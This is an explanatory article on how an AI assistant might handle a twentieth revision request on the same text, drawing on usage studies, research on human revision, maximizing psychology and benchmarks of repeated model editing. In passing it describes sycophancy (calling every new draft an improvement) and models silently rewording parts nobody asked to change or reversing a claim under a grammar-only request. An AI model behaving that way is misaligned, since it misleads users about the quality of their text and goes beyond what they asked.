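# How an AI assistant should respond to the twentieth revision request on the same text

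## The request and the three possible responses

People often use AI chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude as editors. According to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, about two-thirds of the writing tasks that users bring to ChatGPT involve text they supply themselves and want edited, critiqued or translated. An assistant can revise a text as often as the user likes, so some users ask for a tenth version, or a twentieth. How the assistant should respond by then is a difficult design question, because the user may know exactly what the text still lacks or may be acting on an anxiety that each new version makes worse, and the request can be worded much the same way in both cases.

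A job applicant asks an assistant to write a cover letter of about 350 words for a post at a housing charity, then sends twenty revision requests in one afternoon. The assistant could respond to the twentieth in three ways.

In version A, the applicant gives the assistant a new fact or constraint with every request. The applicant remembers a year of volunteering at a night shelter, notices that the advertisement sets a 300-word limit, corrects the dates of an old job, and finds out who will read the letter. The applicant makes the twentieth request after just learning that the charity changed its name last month.

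In version B, the applicant writes "make it better", then "can you improve this?", then "still not right". After the ninth draft, they ask to return to the fourth draft and continue from there. After the sixteenth, they ask for the fourth draft again.

In version C, the applicant worries about giving offence. They ask whether the opening could sound arrogant and whether the line about leaving their last job might seem disloyal, and they want the assistant to soften anything a reader could take badly. The assistant has answered several times that nothing in the letter is likely to offend anyone, and has softened a few phrases anyway. The applicant keeps asking, now sometimes about the softened phrases. The applicant said in their first message that the charity stops taking applications at five o'clock that day.

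### What the user asks for

A revision request asks the assistant to change a text it has already written or edited in the conversation. A targeted request names a fault, a constraint or a goal. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) quotes a student who wanted ChatGPT to keep a whole essay but "just reduce the entire word count by around 300 words". A vague request, usually "make it better", names none of these. Regeneration means asking for a fresh version without saying what was wrong with the last one, and many chat programs have a button for it. The assistant works from the existing draft when it answers a vague request, whereas regeneration discards the draft and runs the original instruction again. Both give the assistant equally little information about what to fix.

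*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives some figures on how often people do these things. Jin and colleagues had a language model sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million real conversations with ChatGPT. Users tried again with some feedback in 26.5% of messages and repeated themselves without any in 4.8%. After the fifth turn, attempts with feedback made up 83% of user messages. Long conversations therefore consist mostly of people telling the assistant what they want changed, which is some reason to begin by reading a long one charitably. The study's categories do not exactly match the ones above. Jin and colleagues counted implicit feedback as feedback, so the larger group probably includes a fair number of vague requests, and the messages concern answers of every kind, not only texts under revision.

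A targeted request may contain nothing new. Kikuta (2026), in *Edit Recommendation*, separated requests that follow from the conversation, such as shortening a text or correcting its errors, from requests that introduce a name, constraint or topic not mentioned in it. Eight language models then tried to predict each user's next request. The best model's five guesses included the right one 57% of the time when the request contained no new information, and 18% of the time when it did. The applicant in version A is supplying new information, which the assistant could not have worked out by rereading the letter.

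Version C is harder to classify. Its requests seem targeted because they name a goal, that the letter should offend nobody, but the assistant has already addressed that goal and said so. The pattern resembles reassurance seeking, in which a person asks again for confirmation they have already received, to reduce anxiety rather than to learn something new. The vague requests of version B might reflect clinical perfectionism, in which people base their self-worth on striving for and meeting demanding standards, and continue despite harm. Or the applicant in version B may correctly sense that something is wrong with the text but be unable to describe it. The wording of a single request is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

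### What the assistant can do

Complying means making the revision. In version C, the assistant would soften one more sentence and return the letter. Commenting means saying something about the text or the process, usually while also revising. The assistant might soften the sentence and add that it has found nothing offensive in the last eight drafts, and that applications close at five. Declining means not revising again, so the assistant would return the letter unchanged and say it is ready.

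Some comments are more intrusive than others. "The last paragraph now repeats the second" is ordinary editing, but "You have asked me this several times" is about the applicant's behaviour, so the assistant should make sure it is true. If the assistant declines, the applicant can still open a new chat, try another company's assistant or change the sentence by hand.

An assistant can agree to revise a text without claiming that the revision improved it. Suppose the applicant in version B writes "make it better" for the twentieth time. The assistant can produce the new draft and say that it is different from the fourth draft but no stronger. The applicant gets the requested draft, and the assistant makes no claim it can't support. To do this, it only has to compare the two drafts, not guess at the applicant's state of mind. If it presents each draft as an improvement regardless, it slides into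 sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. An honest assessment of the draft can often serve the same purpose as a refusal, with less inconvenience to the user.

### What the model has to go on

The language model behind an assistant retains nothing between messages on its own. When the applicant sends the twentieth request, the software sends the model the whole conversation again, including the first instruction and every draft and request. *Using the Messages API*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes this interface as stateless by default, meaning that the developer sends the full history each time. The developer can also write earlier replies that the model never produced. The model therefore receives its nineteen previous revisions as text and has no memory of writing them.

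For a short letter, that record is complete. Twenty drafts of 350 words come to 7,000 words, which current models can easily read at once, so an assistant in version B can compare the newest draft with the fourth. Much longer conversations lose detail. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, since November 2025 the Claude apps have summarised earlier messages when a chat approaches the limit of what the model can read at once.

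The system prompt, a set of standing instructions from whoever runs the assistant, comes before the conversation. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which the company's models follow its own rules together with applicable instructions from developers and users. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian page that carries the English text, instructs the model to help by default and to decline only where helping would create "a concrete, specific risk of serious harm". It also tells the model to treat the user as a capable adult and to stay alert to mental health problems that become clear only as a conversation develops. No version of the cover letter comes close to risking serious harm, so under these instructions the remaining choice is between complying and commenting. However, the published text may not contain all the instructions.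 Anthropic's *System prompts* gives one version of the core prompt for each current model, and other chats use versions that the company does not publish.

The model has no running clock. The prompt for Claude Opus 5 has a slot for the current date and time, but the software developer Willison (2026) noted in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* that the slot occurs only once in the prompt for a sister model, Claude Fable 5.1. A model is idle between messages, and according to *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025), it can estimate elapsed time only from the amount of text or from explicit time markers in it. In version C, then, the conversation may include the five o'clock deadline but not show whether the latest message arrived at two or at ten to five.

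Adding a time to every message helps less than one might expect. For *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) built 1,864 conversations, gave each a short, medium and long gap before the final message, and asked people whether the assistant should look its information up again or answer from what it already had. Without timestamps, models agreed with the human judgments about as often as random guessing would, and with timestamps, none scored above 65% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. The figure is only a rough guide here, because it comes from 2025 models and looking up a flight is different from noticing a deadline. Cheng and colleagues also found that further training was a more promising remedy than instructions in the prompt.

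The model also cannot tell whether the applicant has skipped lunch over this letter, shown it to a friend who liked it, or already sent it. It usually cannot see other chats either, though the exceptions have grown. Memory is on by default for individual Claude accounts, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, but it leaves out health and other sensitive topics unless the user opts in. ChatGPT can draw on past chats when its memory is on, but according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, it does not keep every detail or search the user's history for every response. An applicant who starts a new chat after every fifth draft may therefore look like someone on a second or third revision. If they once mentioned an anxiety disorder in another conversation, the assistant helping with the letter probably won't have that information.

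Preference training partly determines how a model uses what it does see. It adjusts the model towards responses that people, or models standing in for them, rate higher. It uses pairs of responses to the same message, one chosen and one rejected. Developers can train a separate reward model on these pairs to score new responses roughly as the raters would, then train the assistant towards high scores. They can also train the assistant directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with a frozen copy of the model as the baseline. Jin and colleagues draw pairs from ordinary conversations. Where a user asked for a change, a model rewrites the earlier reply accordingly. They discard the rewrite if a reward model scores it below the original; otherwise, the rewrite becomes the chosen response and the original the rejected one. Without this filter,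 every "make it better" would train the model to treat the next draft as better than the last, which matters in a case like version B.

### The missing brakes

A human editor would have slowed this applicant down well before the twentieth draft, without having to say anything about the applicant's habits. Editors get tired, charge by the hour and have other clients. Around the eighth round, the editor's replies get shorter, and the applicant can tell from them that the editor considers the letter finished.

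An assistant does not tire, and it shows no impatience unless its makers design it to. Its revisions also cost very little. Kikuta reports that a list of five suggested edits from the model gpt-6-luna costs about $0.0006 and takes a median of four seconds. A whole letter is longer than five suggestions, but at a similar rate twenty revisions would cost pennies, and a user on a free or flat-price plan would pay nothing extra for them. Such plans do have usage limits, but these do not depend on whether the letter is getting better.

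Some users value this lack of resistance. *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026) studied Chinese women who use an AI boyfriend on the app Soul. Participants described a companion that required no reciprocity, timing or negotiation, and one wrote that "he never makes me feel judged or humiliated". A companion is a different product from an editor, but an applicant who would be ashamed to ask a friend the same question for the twelfth time need not be ashamed to ask an AI editor.

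Fees and embarrassment also stop people from asking for changes that would help them, and the applicant in version A is better off without either. But these limits disappeared for everyone at once, including people who benefited from them. *Better Slow than Sorry* (2025) uses the term positive friction for deliberate moves that slow an interaction for the sake of a long-term benefit, such as a question that makes both sides check an assumption. Designers can add this kind of friction back, but *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), which tested several kinds, found that its value depended on what the user was trying to accomplish and that applying it in a fixed way sometimes frustrated users. According to Claude's release notes, users have been able to set optional break reminders and quiet hours since July 2026, but these depend on the time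 and not on what is happening with the letter.

A rule that stopped all revision at a set number would be fixed friction, and it would affect version A as much as version C. Twenty here just means "many". It is far outside ordinary use, since WildChat conversations average about two and a half turns, but nothing changes in the text or the model between the nineteenth request and the twentieth. If the applicant in version C has asked the same question four times by the sixth request, the assistant has reason to consider commenting then, while in version A it may have no such reason even at the fiftieth.

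## When a twentieth revision is ordinary good work

Revision is legitimate iteration when its rounds add new information, a clearer goal or a tested alternative, however many there have been. New information is a fact or constraint missing from the text, like the charity's new name in version A. A goal becomes clearer when the applicant realises, say, that the letter should open with the night shelter instead of office experience. An alternative has been tested once the user has compared it with the best version so far and kept or rejected it. Even a rejected draft can be progress, because the user no longer has to wonder whether it would be better.

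Ernest Hemingway told *The Paris Review* in 1958 that he had written the last page of his novel *A Farewell to Arms* (1929) 39 times. The surviving manuscripts suggest that he wrote more versions. JFK Library's *Collection Highlights* lists 44 handwritten drafts of the ending, while Cardno (2012), in *A New Twist on an Old Classic*, reports that Hemingway's grandson Seán identified 47, which the publisher Scribner printed in a new edition. At least some of them differed in substance. One rejected ending, which Michigan Public (2015) quotes, addresses the reader: "Catherine died and you will die and I will die". The novel's success suggests that Hemingway stopped at a good ending, but we can't tell from it whether he needed all the drafts or whether the thirtieth was better than the tenth.

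Even Hemingway's answer about rewriting was revised. Kiely (2016), in *Getting the Question Right*, found that in the original typescript Hemingway rewrote the page "before I got it right". The interviewer, George Plimpton, changed this to "before I was satisfied". Without the change, Hemingway's reply when asked next what had stumped him, "Getting the words right", would have sounded like a repetition. Plimpton altered only a few words and could have given his reason, and Kiely considers it the most important change on the page.

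### How experienced writers revise

Research from before AI assistants also suggests looking beyond the number of revisions. *Revision Strategies of Student Writers and Experienced Adult Writers* (Sommers, 1980) compared twenty first-year university students with twenty experienced writers, including journalists, editors and academics. Each person wrote three essays and rewrote each one twice. Sommers sorted the changes by operation (deletion, substitution, addition or reordering) and by level (word, phrase, sentence or theme), and interviewed the writers about their aims.

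Everyone in the study produced the same number of drafts, but the two groups used them very differently. The students mostly swapped words. They noticed repeated words but often missed repeated ideas, and they stopped once they believed they had broken no rules. When Sommers asked why they had not changed more, they typically replied that they "knew something larger was wrong" but did not think moving words around would help. The applicant in version B, who can only write "still not right", may be in the same position.

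The experienced writers used early drafts to find their argument and left most of the wording for later. They made changes at every level, with an imagined critical reader in mind. One usually felt able to keep rewriting forever, and liked the idea that a piece of writing is "never finished, just abandoned". Apparently, someone can be good at revising and still have a nagging sense that the text could be better. But Guislain (1988) points out in *Revision*, a review of this research, that Sommers did not rate the essays for quality. The study therefore shows how experienced writers revise, but not how much their revising helped.

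Guislain also describes a 1981 study by Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte, who classified changes by their effect on meaning. Surface changes neither add nor remove information. They correct spelling, tense or punctuation, or they paraphrase, as when "I was responsible for the rota" becomes "I ran the rota". Meaning changes add or remove content. Some, such as adding how many volunteers were on the rota, would leave a summary of the text unchanged. Others, such as presenting the applicant as a manager instead of a caseworker, would alter the summary.

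Faigley and Witte used this scheme to compare six inexperienced students, six advanced students and six expert adults. The inexperienced students made mostly surface changes. The experts made fewer changes than the advanced students, though when they revised the inexperienced students' essays, they made more of the changes that would alter a summary. These groups were very small, but a larger study that Guislain reviews also gives reason to distrust a count of changes. Lillian Bridwell (1980) gave a hundred final-year school students one class period to write an essay and another to revise it. The second drafts were better than the first, but the most heavily revised papers ranged from the best in the sample to the worst.

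Visible revision is a poor measure of how much a writer revises, partly because writers also revise in their heads before writing anything down. Two applicants may each consider a dozen openings, but only the one who tries them out through an assistant leaves a record of a dozen requests.

### How people revise with an assistant

Mysore, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild*, studied about 250,000 writing sessions from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and 68,000 from WildChat. They had a language model label every message after the user's original request. The common follow-ups, which appeared in roughly 18% to 30% of sessions, were restating or expanding the request, asking about the result, asking for more output, and changing the style or content. Restating a request often clarifies the goal, much as people reword a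 search after seeing the first results, so it need not mean the earlier response failed.

Explicit praise, complaints and thanks appeared in only 1% to 5% of sessions. So an assistant seldom learns that a draft was right, and it shouldn't assume that a new request means the last draft was wrong.

Users asked for more output especially often when they wanted something catchy, such as a product name or an email subject line. They were brainstorming, and someone who asks for ten more names may have found nothing wrong with the first ten. Others were building a script or a fictional character in stages and sometimes asked only for more, a vague request that can be sensible in this kind of work.

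These sessions were short too, with about two follow-ups on average, so they provide little evidence about a twentieth request. Mysore and colleagues also could not ask users why they had sent a message, so they inferred users' motives from the conversations.

### When another round is worth it

A round can add something and still not be worth the trouble. Let p be the chance that the next round produces a version better than the best one so far, V the value of that improvement, and c the cost of the round in time and delay. Another round is worth it when

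p × V > c.

This assumes that the user can recognise the best draft and keeps it, so a failed round loses the user only c. If the user might instead replace the best draft with a worse one, with probability q and loss L, the condition becomes p × V − q × L > c. The answer therefore depends a good deal on how often machine revision damages a text, and the next section reviews the evidence.

The four cases here use invented numbers, with everyone's time valued at £40 an hour and the chance of damage left out. A researcher is applying for a £200,000 grant. The twentieth round has a 5% chance of finding and fixing a real weakness, which would raise the chance of funding by one percentage point, worth £2,000. Reading and checking the new draft takes half an hour. On the last evening, that half-hour also brings a 1% risk of missing the deadline. If the application has a 20% chance of success, it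 is worth £40,000 on average, so the risk costs another £400.

The other text is a message inviting four colleagues to lunch. Nicer wording is worth perhaps £1, and another revision takes three minutes. But if the message gives the wrong day, all four may waste half an hour.

| The next round | p × V | Cost | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant application, two weeks before the deadline | 5% × £2,000 = £100 | £20 | Yes |
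| Grant application, last evening | 5% × £2,000 = £100 | £420 | No |
| Lunch invitation, nicer wording | 20% × £1 = £0.20 | £2 | No |
| Lunch invitation, correcting the day | 100% × £80 = £80 | £2 | Yes |

With two weeks to go, the researcher should keep revising until the chance of finding a weakness falls below 1%. The person planning lunch should not spend even one round on nicer wording, because even a guaranteed improvement would be worth less than the three minutes it takes. They should still correct a wrong day, even if that takes a twentieth round.

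With an assistant, drafting takes almost no effort, but the user still has to read each draft. Most of c is now the time the user spends comparing the new draft with the old one. A user who skips the comparison saves that time but loses most of the benefit, because they no longer know which draft is best.

Past rounds are also evidence about p. In version B, the applicant has gone back to the fourth draft twice, after about a dozen later drafts failed to replace it. If each later draft had a one-in-five chance of beating it, independently of the others, a dozen would all fail only about 7% of the time (0.8^12). So the chance is probably lower than one in five, at least for more rounds of "make it better". A new fact or a named fault would change the estimate, because the next round would be a different kind of attempt.

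### Good enough, or the best

Nobody really knows p or V while editing a cover letter, and working them out would take time. The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people in this position usually satisfice, meaning they set a threshold for what is acceptable and take the first option that passes it. Maximizers look for the best option, which in principle means examining them all. A satisficing applicant might decide at the start that the letter must be accurate, mention the shelter and stay under 300 words, and then stop once it meets those conditions. A maximizing applicant has no such stopping point, because an assistant can always produce another letter.

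Schwartz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Maximizing Versus Satisficing*, built a questionnaire to measure people's tendency to maximize and gave it to 1,747 students and adults. Higher scores went with more regret (a correlation of 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect match), more depression (0.34) and less happiness (−0.25). These associations are moderate and do not show that maximizing makes people unhappy. One item includes the statement "I often do several drafts of even simple things". Answers to it correlated at only 0.33 with the rest of the scale, so a habit of redrafting is weak evidence that someone maximizes in general. Maximizing is also different from perfectionism. In the one sample that completed both measures, the two correlated at just 0.25, and perfectionism did not go with lower happiness.

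Maximizing may still lead to better results. For *Doing Better but Feeling Worse* (2006), Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz surveyed 548 students from eleven colleges and universities three times during their final-year job search. The half with the higher maximizing scores accepted jobs with an average salary of $44,515, 20% more than the other half's $37,085. But they were less satisfied with those jobs, rating them 7.02 out of 9 against 7.58, and reported more stress, worry and other negative feelings at every stage. The salary gap remained after the researchers controlled for grades, university rank and subject, although that analysis covered only a little over a hundred students.

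Maximizers in the study did not get more interviews or offers. Their higher pay seemed to come partly from using more outside information, from careers services, published rankings, family and peers. Their lower satisfaction seemed to come from fantasising about jobs they were not pursuing and wishing they had pursued more options. If the same holds for letters, a revision that uses what a friend at the charity said is more likely to help than one that only produces another version to wonder about. Job searches are only an analogy for revision, though, and students who relied more on outside information also felt worse by the end of the search.

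Later researchers have questioned how reliable the link between maximizing and unhappiness is. *Maximizing as a predictor of job satisfaction and performance* notes that many studies using the same questionnaire replicated the link, but that others have disputed it. *Are maximizers really unhappy* examines whether the result depends on how the questionnaire measures maximizing. The narrower claim that someone can get a better result and like it less does not depend on a general theory of maximizers. An applicant's dissatisfaction with the twentieth draft is some evidence about the draft, but an assistant that treats it as proof of a fault may look for faults that are not there.

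### Four hard cases

When a poet asks for twenty versions of one line, each version gives them an alternative to test by ear, and the sound of the line is much of what they are working on. The requests add no new facts, the goal is hard to state, and a summary of the poem would never change, so this would look like fiddling only by the standards of something like a grant application. Only the poet can judge how much an improvement matters, and if they enjoy the work, the time is hardly wasted. The assistant can't check whether the poet's reasons for rejecting a version are good, and it has little need to.

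A contract lawyer's changes may be just as small, with much more money at stake. Replacing "may" with "shall" can turn an option into a duty. When a clause governs a payment of millions, even a tiny chance of catching an error justifies another round, and many rounds bring new information because the other side has sent comments. The lawyer's main worry is the loss L. If the assistant fixes clause 12 but also rewords clause 7 without telling the lawyer, the revision may be worse than none, so the assistant should change only what the lawyer asked for.

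Someone writing in a second language may ask the assistant many times to "make it sound more natural." The request is vague because the writer doesn't know the language well enough to name the fault, so the assistant has to supply the new information. It can explain that one phrase sounds stiff and another too familiar, and let the writer choose. These rounds are legitimate iteration because they add information, whether it comes from the writer or the assistant. If the assistant swaps phrases without explaining why, the writer is no better able to judge the next draft than the last.

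The user who learns what they want only by seeing versions is the hardest to recognise. One of Sommers's experienced writers worked this way, drafting "until I figure out what I want to say". The early requests can look exactly like aimless regeneration, but later ones may become more specific or combine parts of different drafts, so a run of five or six rounds is easier to judge than a single request. The assistant can also help the user work out what they want sooner by asking questions. *CoWriter (2026)* tested a writing assistant that leads the user through the work and draws out their ideas, and both users and outside readers preferred the resulting documents to those from a strong comparison system. Its developers caution that expert and creative writers may want less guidance, so a user who would rather see another version should be able to have one.

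## What happens to a text that a model revises many times

When a user repeatedly asks a model to polish the same short text, the changes tend to shrink within a few rounds and may stop. The changes can continue, and errors can accumulate, if the user keeps asking for changes in the same direction or has the model take the text apart and rebuild it. Researchers measured both effects in 2025 and 2026, but their studies of polishing stop at ten or twelve versions, so any claim about a twentieth version involves some extrapolation.

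### Polishing that settles

In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 revise the abstracts of 50 papers from ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, ten times each. In every round the model received the paper's title, the latest version of the abstract and the same instruction to improve the clarity, coherence, conciseness and style without changing the content. It did not see any earlier version.

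The researchers measured the change in each round by edit distance, the fewest characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the next. They divided this by the length of the longer version, so that 0 means no change and 1 means everything changed. Turning "I led the team" into "I ran the team" takes three replacements in 14 characters, a distance of 0.21.

A text has reached an exact fixed point when the model returns it unchanged. But a model may keep moving commas in a text that is otherwise finished, so Wu and colleagues also defined an approximate version, the soft fixed point. A text reaches it when two rounds in a row each have an edit distance below 0.02 and change the word count by less than 3%. In a cover letter of 350 words, or about 2,000 characters, each of those rounds could change fewer than 40 characters and add or remove at most ten words.

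All 50 abstracts reached a soft fixed point, after an average of 2.4 rounds at the default temperature. Temperature is a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. At temperature zero, where the model should always pick the most likely next word, the average was 1.4 rounds.

Exact fixed points were less stable. At the default temperature, 94% of the abstracts came back unchanged at least once, but only 56% came back unchanged in the tenth round, so some texts that had stopped changing started again. This happened even at temperature zero, where all 50 abstracts came back unchanged at some point but four changed in the last round. A model that returns a letter unchanged once may still alter it when the user asks again.

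At the default temperature, the average change per round closely followed the curve

Δ(t) = 0.0585 × e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070,

where t is 0 for the first round, 1 for the second and so on. The first part of the formula shrinks by about 60% with each round. The second part is a floor, the small amount of change that remains however long the process runs. The curve gives these values:

| Round | Characters changed per 1,000 | In a letter of 2,000 characters |
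|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.5 | 131 |
| 2 | 30.2 | 60 |
| 3 | 16.2 | 32 |
| 5 | 8.5 | 17 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 14 |
| 20 (extrapolated) | 7.0 | 14 |

Fourteen characters is two or three words. The figure for round twenty extrapolates well beyond the ten rounds measured and depends entirely on the floor, which may be a little too high, since the average change measured in the tenth round was 5.5 characters per 1,000. Small changes could also add up. Ten rounds at the floor would change 70 characters per 1,000 if no round undid another's changes, slightly more than the first round changed. Wu and colleagues saw no sign of such steady drift, but they tested only ten rounds.

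Shrinking edits could mean that the text had improved as far as it could, or that the model had stopped finding changes to make. To check, the researchers gave ten of the abstracts revised at temperature zero to another model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and asked it to compare the original, the first revision and the tenth. It chose the tenth every time. Its average clarity rating was 4.0 out of 5 for the originals, 4.7 for the first revisions and 5.0 for the tenth, and it reported no loss of meaning.

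This result supports repeated polishing, but it comes from only ten abstracts and may simply reflect similar preferences in the two models. The comparison also left out the third version. At temperature zero, an abstract first came back unchanged after 2.6 rounds on average, so the tenth version was probably often almost identical to the third or fourth. The comparison shows that a few rounds beat one, but it gives no evidence that the last six helped.

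The instruction also made the text more likely to settle. The model was to keep any sentence that was already optimal, avoid needless synonym swaps, and revise only where this produced a genuine improvement. A user who types "make it better" doesn't give the model permission to leave sentences alone. The abstracts were also already polished, as published work usually is. Fifteen abstracts from 2020 behaved much the same way, though they changed somewhat more in the first round.

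### The same request twelve times

Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, studied other kinds of work and got far less clear-cut results. They gave four models 50 prompts for scientific ideas, 50 programming problems and 50 hard mathematics problems. Each model answered each prompt and then revised the answer eleven times. Some runs used a vague request ("improve it", "make it better" or "refine it"), and others used a targeted one, such as a request for faster code or a more practical idea.

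After the first turn of the study, the model received only its own last output and the revision request, without the original task. In an ordinary chat, the user's first message stays in view, so the study resembled passing a manuscript through a series of editors who never learn what the author wanted. The models are also old. The strongest was probably Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, and the group included GPT-3.5 Turbo.

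For the scientific ideas, two vague requests that most users would consider the same had quite different effects. Javaji and colleagues converted each version into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and measured how far the embedding moved from one turn to the next. For Claude Sonnet 4, the movement fell from 0.18 at the second turn to 0.07 at the twelfth when the request was "refine it", but was still 0.21 at the eleventh when the request was "improve it".

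A targeted request moved the ideas in the intended direction, sometimes absurdly far. One run began with a proposal for swarms of tiny sensors that follow ocean currents. Asked repeatedly to make it "more novel and surprising", Claude Sonnet 4 proposed engineered plankton, then quantum-entangled organisms, and by the eleventh turn was describing a universe holding in a sneeze. By the third turn, the model that scored the ideas had raised the originality score from 6 to 9 out of 10 and lowered the feasibility score from 5 to 1. Neither score changed in the remaining nine turns. The request for more practical ideas worked better, and by the eighth turn Claude's ideas had nearly perfect scores for clarity and feasibility.

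Code fared worst. When Claude was repeatedly asked to "make it better", its programs grew to about 44 times their original length. When it was asked for speed, 90% of its programs passed their tests at the first turn and almost none did by the fourth. The experiment's design probably explains part of this drop, because a program must use the names and formats that the task specifies, and the models could no longer look these up.

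In mathematics, later turns often helped. Claude's share of correct answers rose from 32% to 45% over the twelve turns, averaged across the requests. Asking for each step in more detail raised Claude's share to 76%, whereas asking for an alternative method often left models below 20%. Writing out a step can reveal that it is wrong. In one problem, though, the model found the right answer at the third turn, kept it until the sixth, then replaced it with a wrong one and defended that until the end.

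A cover letter is very different from these tasks, since it has no test suite and its reader will judge it as a whole. But one problem probably carries over, which is that a request for more of some quality sets no stopping point.

### Long chains of large edits

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested a much harsher form of repeated editing. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes, fiction and music notation. Each edit is paired with another that undoes it. For example, the model might split a ledger into separate files by expense type and then, in a new session, merge the files back into one ledger in date order. Perfect editing would restore the original ledger, so the researchers could score any chain of edits without writing out the correct result of each.

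The score compares content and mostly ignores wording. If a recipe returns with 800 grams of butter instead of 200, it loses a good deal. If it returns with 0.2 kilograms, it loses nothing. Ten of these round trips, or twenty interactions, gave the following results for the best three of the 19 models, where 100 means that nothing was lost:

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 | Runs with at least one drop of 10 points or more |
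|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55% |

In individual runs, documents came through many round trips almost intact and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one, though the averages suggest a slow decline. These sudden failures accounted for over 80% of the damage. Weaker models mostly deleted content, which a user might notice, while the strongest mostly altered it, which is easier to miss. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 interactions, GPT-5.4's score fell to 58.7 and its documents were still losing content.

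The results give a rough estimate of q, the chance that a round damages the text. If Gemini's risk were the same in each of the ten round trips, an overall risk of 38% would mean a little under 5% per trip. That is almost certainly too high for a cover letter. GPT-5.4 still scored 91.4 after twenty interactions on documents of about 750 words, compared with 59.9 on documents ten times as long, and a 350-word letter is shorter than either. Models also did worse at splitting, merging and classifying material than at making local changes, and polishing is nearly all local. The test also included irrelevant files, and GPT-5.4 scored about six points higher without them.

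Polishing also has a different aim, because the user wants to change the original version, while DELEGATE-52 measures whether a document returns to it. An assistant in a chat can check the newest letter against earlier drafts, which the models in DELEGATE-52 couldn't do because each step was a separate session.

After the paper attracted attention, its researchers added cautions in Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking between steps. It reports a loss of 19% to 34% for strong models and points out that this does not measure whether users got what they wanted. Commercial systems can add checks that the experiment left out.

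The tested models date from March 2026 or earlier, and several newer ones have since come out. *Delegent* (2026), a study of coding agents, used GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026), which concerns a medical simulator, was revised with four successive versions of Claude Opus, from 4.7 to 5.5, and with GPT-5.6 Sol. None of these models appears to have a published DELEGATE-52 score, but they would probably do better, since OpenAI's models went from 14.7 with GPT-4o to 71.5 with GPT-5.4 sixteen months later. Even so, when a coauthor of the simulator paper used Claude to propose changes, another team member checked each one against the data and sources, with the help of Opus 5.5, before accepting or rejecting it.

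### Voice, meaning and the size of an edit

An edit can keep every fact in a letter and still make it sound like someone else wrote it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o-mini, and about half of those relied on it heavily. Compared with people who had no assistant, these heavy users found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were just as satisfied with them. Their essays were also 69% more likely to stay neutral on the question.

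Participants chose how much to use the assistant, so some of the difference may reflect the kind of people who rely on one. Those who used it only for information or advice wrote essays similar to the control group's.

A second experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids this problem and is closer to revision. It used 86 student essays from 2021 on self-driving cars, which the students had revised by hand after an expert commented on them. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students'.

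The models changed the essays far more than the students did. One measure compares how often each word appears before and after revision, with 0 meaning no difference. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku, which distorted the essays least of the models, averaged 0.48, and many of GPT-5-mini's revisions exceeded 0.7. The models also made nearly all the essays more formal and impersonal, whereas the students' revisions had no common direction.

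Narrower instructions did not prevent this. When asked for only the necessary corrections, the models still cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and used at least 40% more adjectives, while the students' own revisions typically changed either count by less than 5%. The lost pronouns would matter in a cover letter, which depends heavily on the word "I". Asked to correct only grammar, Claude Haiku changed one essay's claim that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The new claim contradicted the essay's conclusion, which was still that America was not ready for self-driving cars.

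This is hard to reconcile with the perfect marks for meaning that Gemini gave the conference abstracts. The kind of text explains some of the difference. An abstract is already impersonal and close to the style that models tend to write in, so a model has much less voice to remove than in a student essay. The measures also differ, because embeddings respond to wording as well as meaning and may exaggerate how far an argument has shifted. The three models were also small and inexpensive. Still, the reversed comparison is a real error, and it came from the mildest request in the study.

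Abdulhai and colleagues tested only one round of revision. If later rounds affect a text as they did the conference abstracts, most of the damage to a writer's voice happens in the first round or two, and the style then changes little. Stopping at the tenth version instead of the twentieth would do little to restore the voice. The applicant would have to return to an early draft or to their own sentences.

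Longer sequences can also make a sound draft worse. Gooding, Lopez-Rivilla and Grefenstette (2025), in *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents*, had three models from 2024 propose improvements to documents and make them in ten successive batches of five. After each batch, people compared the result with the original. GPT-4o added little text, and people rated its documents steadily higher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the proposed edits most accurately but inserted the most text, and its documents drifted further from the originals and got lower ratings. Readers disliked heavy additions from all three models, even where the model had made each one correctly.

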